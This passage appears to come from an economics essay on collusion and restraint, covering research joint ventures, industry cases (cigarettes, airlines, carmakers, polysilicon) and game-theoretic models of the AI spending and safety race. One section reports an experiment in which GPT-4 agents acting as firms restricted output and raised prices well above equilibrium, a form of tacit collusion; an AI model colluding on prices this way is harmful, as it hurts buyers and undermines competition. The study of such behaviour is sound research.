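The model assumes that the firms can bind themselves to their research plans. If they can enforce an agreement only by threatening to retaliate, they may struggle to hold back even when they want to. Steen and Sørgard also summarise Volker Nocke's study of this problem, which looks at research that improves products. When spillovers are large, firms do little research even without an agreement, so the threat of going back to competing on research does very little to deter cheating.

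### Joint ventures and mergers

In a research joint venture, firms share their results, which in the model raises β to 1. They may also set their research budgets together. A merged firm shares results and also sets a single price. We can compare these arrangements using the same numbers, starting from no spillover.

| Arrangement | Research per firm | Unit cost | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
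| Separate research | 7.5 | 32.5 | 55.0 | 394 |
| Joint budgets, results kept private | 3.5 | 36.5 | 57.6 | 424 |
| Shared results, separate budgets | 3.8 | 32.5 | 55.0 | 478 |
| Shared results, joint budgets | 8.6 | 22.9 | 48.6 | 514 |
| Merger (half of total profit) | 10.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 600 |

If the firms share results but keep separate budgets, each does half as much research because it can rely on the other's. Each also benefits from both firms' work, so production costs and the prices buyers pay don't change. Research spending falls by three quarters, because it rises with the square of the amount of research done. Prices stay exactly the same only because of the particular equations in this model, but a joint venture can cut duplicated research without necessarily raising prices.

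Firms and buyers both do better when the firms also set their research budgets together. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) likewise found that firms do the least research when they share results without coordinating budgets, and typically the most when they do both. A merged firm does even more research and has the lowest costs, but buyers pay the highest price because no rival is left.

Competition authorities have therefore been more lenient towards research cooperation than price fixing. When Steen and Sørgard wrote, European rules exempted such cooperation from the ban on agreements between competitors if the firms had a combined market share below 25% and met certain other conditions. But research cooperation may also help firms fix prices. In a model by Stephen Martin, a firm that undercuts the agreed price also loses its place in the research partnership, so it has more to lose by cheating.

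A merger avoids the problem of enforcement because no separate rival remains to cheat. The Norwegian cement producers merged in 1968, when Norway had no effective merger control, and the new company then closed the excess capacity. For that year, Röller and Steen estimate that a merger was worth 11 million kroner more to Norway than the cartel, but 120 million less than competition.

### When collusion brings better products

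All these models fix the number of firms, but the profits from collusion may attract new ones. *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars* (Fershtman and Pakes, 1999) computes how an industry would develop if firms could enter, leave and invest in better products. It compares a version in which firms can collude on price with one in which they can't, perhaps because of an active competition authority.

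The colluding industry offered more and better products, though often at higher prices. Collusion left buyers better off, because they gained more from the variety and quality than they lost on price. As in the Norwegian cement cartel, the prospect of collusive profits encouraged firms to invest, but the firms in this model spent the money on things buyers wanted rather than on cement to export at a loss.

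Only the colluding industry had price wars. Collusion was hard to sustain when one firm fell far behind or a newcomer entered with a poor product. A firm that will probably leave the market soon has few future profits to lose by cheating, and its rivals have a reason to cut prices to push it out.

Fershtman and Pakes reached these results by computing particular examples, so other assumptions about demand or the cost of entry could reverse them. Some evidence suggests that collusion does attract entry. Starc and Wollmann (2022), in *Does Entry Remedy Collusion?*, found that price fixing by American makers of generic drugs drew in many new competitors, which brought prices down. However, regulatory approval delayed most of these entrants by two to four years.

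### Language models that choose output and investment

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) tested whether language models acting as firms would collude if they controlled both output and investment. In every period, each model chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its unit cost for that period. It was told its own past choices, costs and profits, as well as the market price and total output, but not the formulas behind them or what kind of rival it faced.

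OpenAI's GPT-4 played well against predictable opponents, ending at or close to the Nash equilibrium in all three runs against a program that always played the equilibrium and all three against one that always gave the best reply to the previous period. Two copies of GPT-4 playing each other in nine runs of 300 periods produced less than the equilibrium amount, sometimes only half of it. Average prices late in the runs were between 10% and more than 80% above equilibrium. Investment stayed much closer to its equilibrium level and never fell below about 80% of it.

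In a market of five unequal firms, prices were 12% to 32% above equilibrium. The four larger firms held back output, while the smallest produced more than its equilibrium amount and at times more than doubled its equilibrium profit. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the two largest firms with programs that always played the best reply, the price fell almost to its equilibrium level.

The programs held back on output but not on investment, which looks like partial collusion, but the experiment couldn't have shown restraint on investment. Deshpande and Jacobson capped investment at 20% of each firm's starting profit, and investing the full amount was nearly always the most profitable choice. A firm's investment also affected its rival only through output. The programs therefore had no wasteful race to escape, and investing fully was consistent with both competition and full collusion.

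Restricting output was also unusually profitable in this market. Under the assumed demand curve, buyers spend the same total amount however much the firms produce, so two firms that both halve their output collect the same revenue at about half the production cost.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the programs held back deliberately. Firms that switched to best replies would have returned to equilibrium from every situation that arose in the two-firm runs, taking about three periods on average. The equilibrium was therefore easy to reach, but this does not explain why the programs stayed away from it. The experiment did not establish whether the programs would have punished a rival that expanded. There were also few runs, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about how current models would behave.

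## What happened when industries held back together

The Norwegian cement producers agreed on sales but left each other free to build capacity. Firms in four other industries went further, or allegedly did: cigarette makers held back on advertising, airlines on seats, carmakers on technology, and Chinese producers of solar-grade silicon on factories.

### Cigarette advertising after 1971

In April 1970, President Nixon signed a law that banned cigarette commercials on American television and radio from 2 January 1971, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. No firm had to trust its rivals to obey, because nobody can hide a broadcast commercial and the government enforced the ban. But the firms could still advertise in print, and they moved their spending there.

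They had good reason to welcome a truce. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (Gallet, 1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on the demand for cigarettes before or after the ban. In terms of the earlier test, m was close to zero, and advertising mostly moved smokers between brands. For a while m may even have been negative. According to *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, broadcasters had to air one anti-smoking advertisement for every four cigarette advertisements from 1968 through 1970. When a firm bought more airtime, broadcasters therefore had to air more warnings, which its rivals' customers saw too.

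The warnings went off the air along with the commercials, and cigarette sales rose at first, according to EBSCO. A 1979 Cato Institute commentary described the ban as a clear case of "industry's using regulation for its own purposes".

Any savings from the ban were short-lived. Qi (2013), in *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, reports that the industry's advertising spending fell sharply after the ban but passed its old level within five years. Suppose a ban in the running example cuts each firm's spending from 4 to 0, and spending then climbs back by 1 a year. At 10% interest, the savings are worth about 9 to each firm, compared with 44 if spending stayed at 0.

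Qi attributes 74% of the rebound to industry dynamics and 26% to learning, presumably about how to sell cigarettes without television. In the kind of equilibrium Qi uses, each firm responds to its own position and to the path it expects the industry to follow, without tracking individual rivals. Firms in the model therefore don't punish each other, and spending can recover without any firm having broken a truce. Despite the rebound, the ban may still have been saving the firms money after five years, because spending might have grown even faster without it.

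The evidence on profits and entry is indirect. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers were significantly more likely to stay with their usual brand after the ban. That would protect established firms from newcomers, which could no longer advertise on television. Gallet found that advertising had stimulated competition before the ban, which also suggests that the firms gained when advertising fell. But the 1986 study also found that demand became more sensitive to price, which gives firms more reason to undercut each other. It is plausible that the industry gained for the first few years, but doubtful that it did after that.

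### Airlines and "capacity discipline"

Executives of large American airlines have often told investors that the industry needs "capacity discipline", which seems to mean offering fewer seats than demand would justify. They say this on earnings calls, the quarterly calls in which a listed company discusses its results with analysts. The transcripts are public, so other airlines can read them.

Talk of this kind could help a cartel. Airlines have the problem Stigler described with secret discounts, because they see each other's list prices but not what passengers pay, and weather and local events keep shifting demand. In Green and Porter's model, communication would add nothing because every firm sees the same market price. But Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna have recently shown in theory that when each firm has only its own unreliable evidence, even cheap talk can sustain collusion that would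 otherwise fail, because the firms can check what they hear against what they see.

Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, tested whether airlines offered fewer seats after such talk. They searched 520 transcripts from 11 airlines, covering late 2002 to 2016, for the phrase. They also read 248 transcripts that mentioned capacity together with demand or GDP, and counted the 105 that all three judged relevant. The idea came up in 41% of calls by "legacy" carriers, the established network airlines such as Delta and United, but in 7% of Southwest's.

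They then looked at routes between pairs of airports. They counted a route as having communication if at least two legacy carriers served it and all of them had mentioned capacity discipline in their latest calls. Over the next three months, each airline offered an estimated 2.02% fewer seats on such a route than otherwise expected, with a margin-of-error range of roughly 0.8% to 3.2%. For a legacy carrier with average capacity, 2% is about 240 seats a month, or one or two flights.

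Airlines may talk about discipline when demand is weak and they would have cut seats anyway. To account for this, Aryal and colleagues controlled for each airline's usual capacity on each route, anything that affected its whole network in a given quarter, and trends at both airports, so a national recession or a jump in fuel prices should mostly not affect their results. They also looked for cuts in situations where honest warnings about demand should have led to them but coordination would not.

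| Who talked about capacity discipline | Change in an airline's seats |
|---|---|
| All legacy carriers on the route | −2.0% |
| Only the airline itself | +1.7% |
| An airline with the route to itself | +2.6%, or no clear change among monopoly routes alone |
| All legacy carriers but one | no clear change |
| Every legacy carrier except the airline itself | no clear change |

In the last row, an airline that had said nothing did not react to bad news from all its rivals. This is evidence against another explanation, that the airlines were sharing honest information about demand without coordinating, because the silent airline should then have reacted.

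These checks make weak demand alone an unlikely explanation, but the result has weaknesses. When Aryal and colleagues defined routes by city instead of by airport, they found no effect until they dropped New York and Washington. On routes that legacy carriers shared with low-cost airlines, the low-cost airlines cut seats more than the legacy carriers did (3.4% against 2.0%), although a firm outside a cartel would normally expand when the members cut back. In one diagnostic test, airlines offered slightly more seats in the period before they talked, and the link was statistically significant. The researchers found this reassuring, but such a link usually counts against the assumption they were testing, that talk doesn't depend on earlier shocks to capacity. They advise caution in treating the estimates as proof of collusion.

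Passengers probably lost a little. Average fares rose by about 0.6%, though that could be chance, and flights were spread no more evenly over the day. Total seats on the route fell by 1.7%. With the same share of seats filled, revenue would have dropped by about 1%, so the airlines could have gained only by cutting costs or filling a larger share.

Passengers' lawyers have made the broader claim in court that American, Delta, Southwest and United conspired to limit capacity between 2009 and mid-2015. The Justice Department investigated the same suspicion and reportedly closed its inquiry without finding grounds for a case, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2023). American settled for $45 million and Southwest for $15 million, both to avoid further legal costs, according to ch-aviation. Delta and United deny the claim. They blame weak demand,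 fuel prices and the financial crisis for their cuts, which United called "perfectly rational Economics 101", Skift (2023) reported.

In September 2023 the judge refused to dismiss the claims against the airlines before trial (*In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation*, 2023). The price of fuel had fallen from a peak of $4.81 a gallon in September 2008 to $1.11 by March 2009, and the plaintiffs asked why the airlines kept limiting capacity after that. The airlines replied that they had grown at different rates and moved into each other's hubs. The plaintiffs answered that a conspiracy to restrict total supply doesn't require every firm to do the same on every route.

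Delta also argued that a conspiracy needs a way to punish cheats, and that nobody punished it for adding seats from 2013 to 2015. The objection has some force, since a limit deters nobody if a member can openly break it without being punished. The plaintiffs replied that other airlines and investors had put pressure on Delta, and that its capacity stayed below its earlier level. The judge decided only that a jury could reasonably infer a conspiracy. In September 2025 she refused to let Delta and United appeal immediately, as MLex's *United, Delta denied quick appeal in US price-fixing case over domestic airfare* (2025) reported.

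Three large mergers between 2008 and 2013 make those years harder to interpret, because an airline with fewer rivals had less reason to add seats whether or not it listened to the others' calls. When Aryal and colleagues allowed an airline to behave differently against each set of rivals, the estimated cut shrank to 1.5%.

### The carmakers' tanks

The German carmakers' agreement concerned the size of the tanks that hold AdBlue, a urea solution that many diesel cars inject into their exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. More thorough cleaning uses more of the fluid, so a carmaker that wants to do better than the law requires must fit a larger tank or ask drivers to refill it more often. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department on the day of the decision, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated tank sizes and the distance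 between refills from June 2009 to October 2014. They also exchanged figures on how much AdBlue they assumed a car would use.

The firms' coordination suggests each thought a rival might compete by offering cleaner exhaust or less frequent refills. If buyers had cared about neither, no firm would have gained by fitting a bigger tank, and there would have been little need to coordinate. Rivals could measure a car's tank once it was on sale, but a carmaker surprised by a better design would probably have needed years to respond. The Commission's letter describes no punishment for a firm that stopped coordinating.

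The Commission fined Volkswagen €502.3 million and BMW €372.8 million. Both fines include a 20% reduction because the legal theory was new, as the law firm Reed Smith (2021) explains. Volkswagen got a further 45% off for cooperating with the investigation, and each got 10% off for settling. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Such a reward gives firms another way to defect, which they can use after the truce has ended, when rivals can no longer retaliate by competing harder.

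The Commission treated the agreement as a restriction of competition "by object", meaning one so harmful by nature that the Commission need not show any effect. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2021) notes that the EU treaty specifically lists limits on technical development among forbidden agreements. Because the Commission did not need to show an effect, the carmakers could not defend themselves by claiming they never carried out the agreement, according to a commentary published by Wolters Kluwer. The decision is therefore good evidence that three rivals agreed to hold back, which all of them acknowledged, but it does not measure how much they saved or how much dirtier the air became.

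The letter is more informative about which kinds of cooperation are acceptable. The department saw no reason to pursue the firms for standardising the AdBlue filler neck, jointly developing dosing software, or setting minimum quality requirements for parts. It accepted the requirements partly because each firm stayed free to demand more; the firms could not agree to cap quality. They could also agree on what to tell lawmakers about future emission rules, provided they didn't use those talks to coordinate their conduct in the market.

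### Buying and closing polysilicon plants

Manufacturers make most solar panels from polysilicon, a purified form of silicon. By 2025 China's producers had built far more capacity than they could use, and low prices had pushed many solar firms close to ruin. As a remedy, the six largest producers proposed raising about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) to buy and idle roughly a third of the country's capacity, according to pv magazine's *China’s competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026).

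The six had nearly 2.5 million tonnes of yearly capacity, and all other producers had about 0.7 million. To close a third of the total, more than 1 million tonnes, the six would have had to idle some of their own plants even after closing everyone else's. Closing that much would have cost them about 47,000 yuan per tonne of yearly capacity, slightly less than the price of a tonne of polysilicon in January 2026.

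The plan to close plants was harder to cheat on than a promise to produce less, because a firm can't raise output at a plant that no longer exists. But an idled plant can restart, and if prices recovered, someone might build a new one. Each producer would also rather let the others pay for the closures, since all of them would benefit from the higher price.

The firms had begun to coordinate in July 2025 through commitment letters and supply adjustments. PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon leaders warned off coordination over monopoly concerns* (2026) reports that in December they set up a joint company with 3 billion yuan. That was 6% of what the buyout needed. By November polysilicon prices had risen 38.9% since the start of the year, but prices of solar modules, the finished panels, had risen only 2.3%. Firms at the stages in between seem to have absorbed most of the increase. Government pressure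 on the industry to curb oversupply may have caused some of the rise in polysilicon prices.

China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, called the producers and their trade association to a closed meeting on 6 January 2026. According to pv magazine's unnamed sources, the regulator banned them from making agreements on output, capacity, prices, quotas and profit sharing, and from exchanging information about prices and production. The firms had two weeks to submit corrective plans. The association suspended its monthly coordination meetings. Polysilicon futures fell 9% on 8 January and another 8% the next day, which suggests that traders had expected the restraint to work.

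Nothing suggests the joint buyout has since resumed. In February Tongwei, the largest of the six, said it would instead buy one competitor, Qinghai Lihao. pv magazine's *Tongwei plans to acquire polysilicon competitor Qinghai Lihao* (2026) interpreted this as a shift from coordinated capacity management to mergers. The regulator announced on 24 September that it had cleared the deal without conditions, according to *市场监管总局无条件批准通威收购丽豪清能股权案* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Together the two firms have more than 1.1 million tonnes of capacity, about a third of the earlier national total. The regulator reasoned that the market still had ample capacity and many competitors, and said it wanted firms to use mergers to escape destructive competition.

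Producers are also still trying to limit price competition. In August 2026 eight of them publicly pledged not to sell below a cost benchmark, according to Zhang's *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. This looks close to what the regulator had banned in January, but the state is now working towards the same end. *Beijing moves to rein in solar price war* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that oversupply has pushed polysilicon prices below average production cost, and that new standards for energy use and cost accounting are meant to help regulators police below-cost sales and drive out inefficient plants. A price floor does not by itself remove the spare capacity, and if it holds, it may even keep open some of the plants that the six firms had wanted to close.

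### Comparing the four cases

| | Firms | Could rivals see cheating? | Outside enforcement | Effect on buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | All makers selling in the US | Yes, at once | A law | Disputed |
| Airlines | Four accused; usually two or three legacy carriers on an affected route | Seats yes, after a delay; actual fares no | None; investors allegedly applied pressure | Fares up perhaps 0.6% |
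| Carmakers | Three groups | Yes, once a car was on sale | None | Less choice of cleaner cars or rarer refills; size unknown |
| Polysilicon | Six, with about 78% of capacity | Closed plants yes; output less easily | None for the buyout; the state now backs price discipline | Polysilicon up 38.9% before the regulator stepped in, modules 2.3% |

All four industries had few firms, as the theory would predict, but none of the cases is a crowded industry that could serve as a comparison. Seeing what rivals were doing seems not to have been enough to produce restraint, since cigarette makers could watch each other's commercials every evening and kept buying airtime until the law stopped them. The state enforced restraint in that case but punished or stopped it in the car and polysilicon cases. Rivals who want to hold back together therefore have to consider whether the authorities will support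 or oppose them, as well as whether they can detect cheating.

When one option was closed to them, the cigarette makers moved their advertising to print, and the polysilicon producers turned from closing plants together to mergers and a price pledge. An analyst who measured only the original restraint would misjudge both industries.

These cases may not be a good guide to other industries, because they are only the ones that came to light. The carmakers' agreement became public because Daimler confessed, the airlines talked in front of investors, and the polysilicon plan was too large to keep quiet. The sample leaves out failed attempts and undetected successes, because managers who propose a truce over dinner and get nowhere leave no record, and neither do rivals who hold back for decades without exchanging a word.

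The two gaps bias the evidence in opposite directions. Suppose 100 groups of rivals try to hold back, and 40 succeed. If outsiders learn of one success in eight and one failure in thirty, they will see five successes and two failures, and may conclude that restraint usually works. If they instead learn of one success in twenty and one failure in five, they will see two successes and twelve failures, and may conclude that restraint rarely works. The true success rate is 40% in both scenarios. Collecting more cases would not help unless researchers also knew how likely successes and failures each were to become known.

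Some evidence is less affected by this problem. Aryal and colleagues compared routes where every legacy carrier had talked with routes where some had not, so their estimate doesn't rely on routes that were investigated. Laboratory experiments record every attempt to collude, including failed ones, but the participants are students rather than company directors. Where cartels were legal, as in Norwegian cement, firms had no reason to hide their agreements, so their archives should give a fairer sample than competition authorities' files.

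## Which game AI developers are playing

AI companies are in two races at once, spending heavily on data centres and trying to build more capable systems than their rivals. If the spending proves wasteful, shareholders will bear most of the loss, but a race to build dangerous systems could harm everyone. A company could be in a prisoner's dilemma in one race but not the other, so we need to apply the payoff test to each separately.

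### The spending race

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre operators could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover, as reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

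Executives say that investing too little would be the bigger risk. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, said, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (quoted in Lake (2026), *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). Amazon's management told analysts it expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. These statements fit both a prisoner's dilemma, in which a late firm loses customers to its rivals, and deadlock, in which it misses new business that would have justified the cost anyway.

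To tell the two apart, we need to know how much new profit the spending must bring in. Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which last around six years, and the rest into data centres, which last seven to 40 years. Suppose Amazon and Microsoft split their spending the same way, their data centres last 20 years, and their cost of capital is 10% a year. The $390 billion they plan to invest in 2026 must then earn about $74 billion a year for the first six years to pay for itself.

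*Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that sales at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48% to $33.2 billion in the third quarter. Amazon's cloud sales grew 39% to $46 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Together the two were selling about $95 billion a year more than a year earlier. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled over the same period, so the three can't simply have been taking customers from each other. But these figures measure sales rather than profits, and much of the growth probably came from data centres built before 2026. The figures are compatible with both a dilemma and deadlock.

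Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, gave a good reason to doubt that the new data centres will stand empty when she said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (quoted in Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). The firms could still face a dilemma, because when capacity is scarce, firms that hold back together can charge more for what they already have, as in the earlier model of firms that agree on capacity. They might therefore earn more by building less even if every server were busy, but their customers would pay higher prices.

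A dilemma is more plausible in internet search, because AI answers partly replace a product that was already very profitable. Growth in Google's search revenue fell from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. According to Finance.ua, citing the *Financial Times*, Alphabet's management admits that AI answers do not yet earn as much advertising revenue as ordinary search links. Google might therefore have preferred that nobody offer AI answers, but if it alone held back, it could lose users to a rival's chatbot.

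Investors have become less patient. Shontell (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its third-quarter results, and that the investment bank Jefferies has warned the boom will most likely end in massive destruction of American capital. Some business customers are choosing cheaper models and watching their AI bills more closely, according to Hindustan Times' *Google, Microsoft, Amazon face investor pressure to justify massive AI spending*. If demand weakens, spending that was worthwhile for the whole group could become a prisoner's dilemma.

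Even without collusion, investors could stop the race by making it more expensive for firms to raise money. Elon Musk says lenders have "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres (Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*). The four largest spenders have so far kept spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, but only because its suppliers delivered capacity late.

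### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of the capability race, in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises it, each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. More safety means slower progress, and a disaster leaves every competitor with nothing. The competitors may also differ in enmity, the model's term for how much they mind a rival's safe victory.

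Suppose a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e is the enmity. Firm A is ahead, and B can overtake it only by choosing safety at least 0.2 lower than A's. If A chooses safety s, B can expect (1 − e)s from staying behind and about s − 0.2 from overtaking. B will overtake if e × s is more than 0.2, so A can stay ahead only if its safety is no higher than 0.2/e.

If e is 1, losing is as bad for B as a disaster, and A can be only 20% safe. If e is 0.4, A can be 50% safe, and if e is 0.2 or less, A can be completely safe. A developer's safety therefore depends on both how far ahead it is and how much its rivals expect to share in its success.

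If the firms are evenly matched, any enmity at all pushes both down to zero safety, and disaster is certain. Neither firm would go from full safety to none in a single step, but each has a reason to be slightly less safe than the other. If both start at 100%, a firm that drops to 99% is sure to win and gives up almost no safety. Its rival then drops to 98%, and so on. Real races are less extreme, since a slightly faster developer is only slightly more likely to win, but firms may still reach by small steps a level of risk that none of them would have chosen at the start.

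### RAND's model of two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race between two countries, each directing its own companies. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates, which reduces safety. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of c from the added danger.

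Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. Countries that move at the same pace are equally likely to be first, but a country that stays at the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has only a 25% chance.

| | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to baseline** | 60, 60 | 40 − c, 80 − c |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 80 − c, 40 − c | 60 − c, 60 − c |

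If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country gains 20 − c by accelerating. If its rival accelerates, the danger exists anyway, so the country gains 20 by accelerating too. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when c is less than 20 and in a stag hunt when it is more. In general, they are in a dilemma if

(½ − x)(V₁ − V₂) > c,

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of being first and second, and x is the chance that the slower country still comes first. If second place were worth 60 instead of 20, the dilemma would end when c reached 10. Sharing the gains can therefore make restraint possible at a lower level of danger.

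Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Suppose both earn the same profits from ordinary AI in the meantime whatever they do, c is 10, and AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each round. The countries would be in a dilemma if they chose only once, but here they can use the grim trigger. A country that accelerates has better odds for one round before its rival follows, an advantage worth 0.2 × 20 = 4. But both then keep accelerating until AGI arrives, so the country also bears the full expected loss of 10, which is why it holds back.

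Cheating is worth more if the rival needs several rounds to notice. The gain is about 9.8 after three rounds, still slightly less than 10, and about 11.8 after four. The ordinary profits also affect restraint, which is easier if joint acceleration reduces them, for example through wasted spending, and harder if a country that accelerates alone earns more while it waits for AGI.

The repeated version probably makes restraint look easier than it is. In it, a country that cheats loses its whole lead as soon as its rival accelerates, and acceleration doesn't make AGI arrive any sooner. Retaliation would deter less if the lead lasted, as the earlier section on lasting investments showed. The two countries also agree about the size of the danger, but real governments may not. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that the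 possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry between the United States and China worse, but that cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### How many developers, and how much computing power

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause disaster when it arrives.

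When there are more than a critical number of companies, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would affect a company whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". For example, a company that expected to lose 5 by racing and 8 by staying out while the others raced would race, even though it would lose nothing if everyone stopped.

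The critical number also determines whether more computing power makes the race safer. If every company has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. The risk of disaster also rises if there are more companies than the critical number, but it falls if there are fewer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Presumably a company that expects to profit from AGI has more reason to make sure it survives. Limiting the supply of chips could therefore raise the risk of disaster in an industry with only two or three developers.

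*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), an earlier paper, gives a different reason why more computing power can either increase or reduce safety. In its model, cheaper computing reduces safety if stronger systems need enough extra work to make them safe. But a large enough subsidy to a single developer can produce as much safety as the government wants, because that developer can afford to be both fast and careful.

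In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates two reasons for racing. A faster developer has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the model, each developer chooses once how much of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. In the main example, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

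Removing the contest for the prize would by itself close over 90% of that gap in risk, or 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%. These percentages are less informative than they look, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then made the contest as strong as it had to be for developers to choose that speed. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the model's other motives can't explain.

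A more useful result is that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, because its rivals slow down only partly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals slow down when one company credibly commits to caution. A developer that slows down alone may therefore do some good without ending the race.

### The case against calling it a prisoner's dilemma

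*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models two sides choosing whether to build superintelligence at all. If neither builds it, each gets a payoff of 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, the other loses as much as the builder gains. If the builder loses control, both suffer a disaster. If both build, each is equally likely to get there first, and the risk of disaster is the same as if only one had built.

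Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90. The table shows what A can expect at two levels of risk.

| | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 5 | −10 |
| Only B builds | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5%, A does better to build whatever B does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, A wants to build only if B does, which makes it a stag hunt. If W is the value of winning and D the size of the loss from disaster, the game changes when the probability of disaster reaches

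W/(W + D),

which is 10% here. Amodei and Musk have each given probabilities of 10% or more. The essay concludes that a deal to stop is feasible by the lab heads' own lights, at least as far as the incentives go.

The answer depends heavily on how much better winning is than the status quo. One commenter on the essay pointed out that superintelligence could let an individual decision-maker live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If the gain from winning is as large as the loss from disaster, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%.

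*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers the interests of people alive today, warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. If such harm makes a joint pause worth −5 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 15%. Below about 5.6%, the game becomes deadlock, in which both sides would rather race than pause together.

The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, and the essay uses this to answer people who think fear of a rival's victory rules out an agreement. But the worse it is to lose, the more the sides must trust each other. At a 20% risk of disaster and a payoff of −10 for losing, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to do the same. If the payoff for losing is −40, A must be at least 67% sure. The game is still a stag hunt, but the sides are less likely to reach the good outcome.

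They may also disagree about the risk. If A puts it at 20% and B at 5%, B will build regardless of what A does. A knows this and builds too, even though it considers the risk too high. With several developers, the most optimistic one can keep the others in the race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the winner takes almost the whole prize, and a higher risk of catastrophe makes firms deploy under a wider range of conditions, even when they expect a loss from deploying. The paper calls these conditions the "suicide region". The two views conflict less than they seem to, because joint racing is also an equilibrium in a stag hunt.

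I think the more serious problem for the stag-hunt view is that developers also choose how fast to build.

Suppose both developers are already building carefully, and one can raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points by accepting one more point of disaster risk. If winning is worth 20 more than losing, it gains about 2 from the better odds and loses about 0.9 from the added risk. If both do this, their odds of winning stay the same and each is about 0.9 worse off. Two developers could therefore be in a stag hunt over whether to build and a prisoner's dilemma over how fast to build, much like the firms that undercut each other's safety one point at a time.

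Other critics of racing dispute the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma, which it presents as a central assumption of the case for racing. It argues that advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A commenter on the stag-hunt essay suggested that the loser's AI may be dangerous too. If each system has an independent 20% chance of causing disaster, the risk is 36% when both build. A would then expect a payoff of −32.4 from joining the race and −26 from staying out, so it would stay out even if B raced.

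All these models reduce the race to one choice or the same choice repeated. Developers can also respond to each other's progress, and analyzing those responses requires the dynamic models in the next section.

### What the answers at Davos can tell us

Fudenberg and Koh recount that Hassabis and Amodei, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, both favoured a pause if every competitor joined it. Even if they were sincere, their answers would not show that the developers are in a stag hunt.

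A developer can advocate a joint pause without being willing to keep to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer sincerely wants everyone to pause, but it would want to resume once the others had stopped. In a stag hunt, it wants the joint pause and would keep to it. Only a developer in deadlock would honestly say that it doesn't want a joint pause, and even it might claim to want one to please the public, since it gives up nothing by agreeing to a pause that nobody expects to happen.

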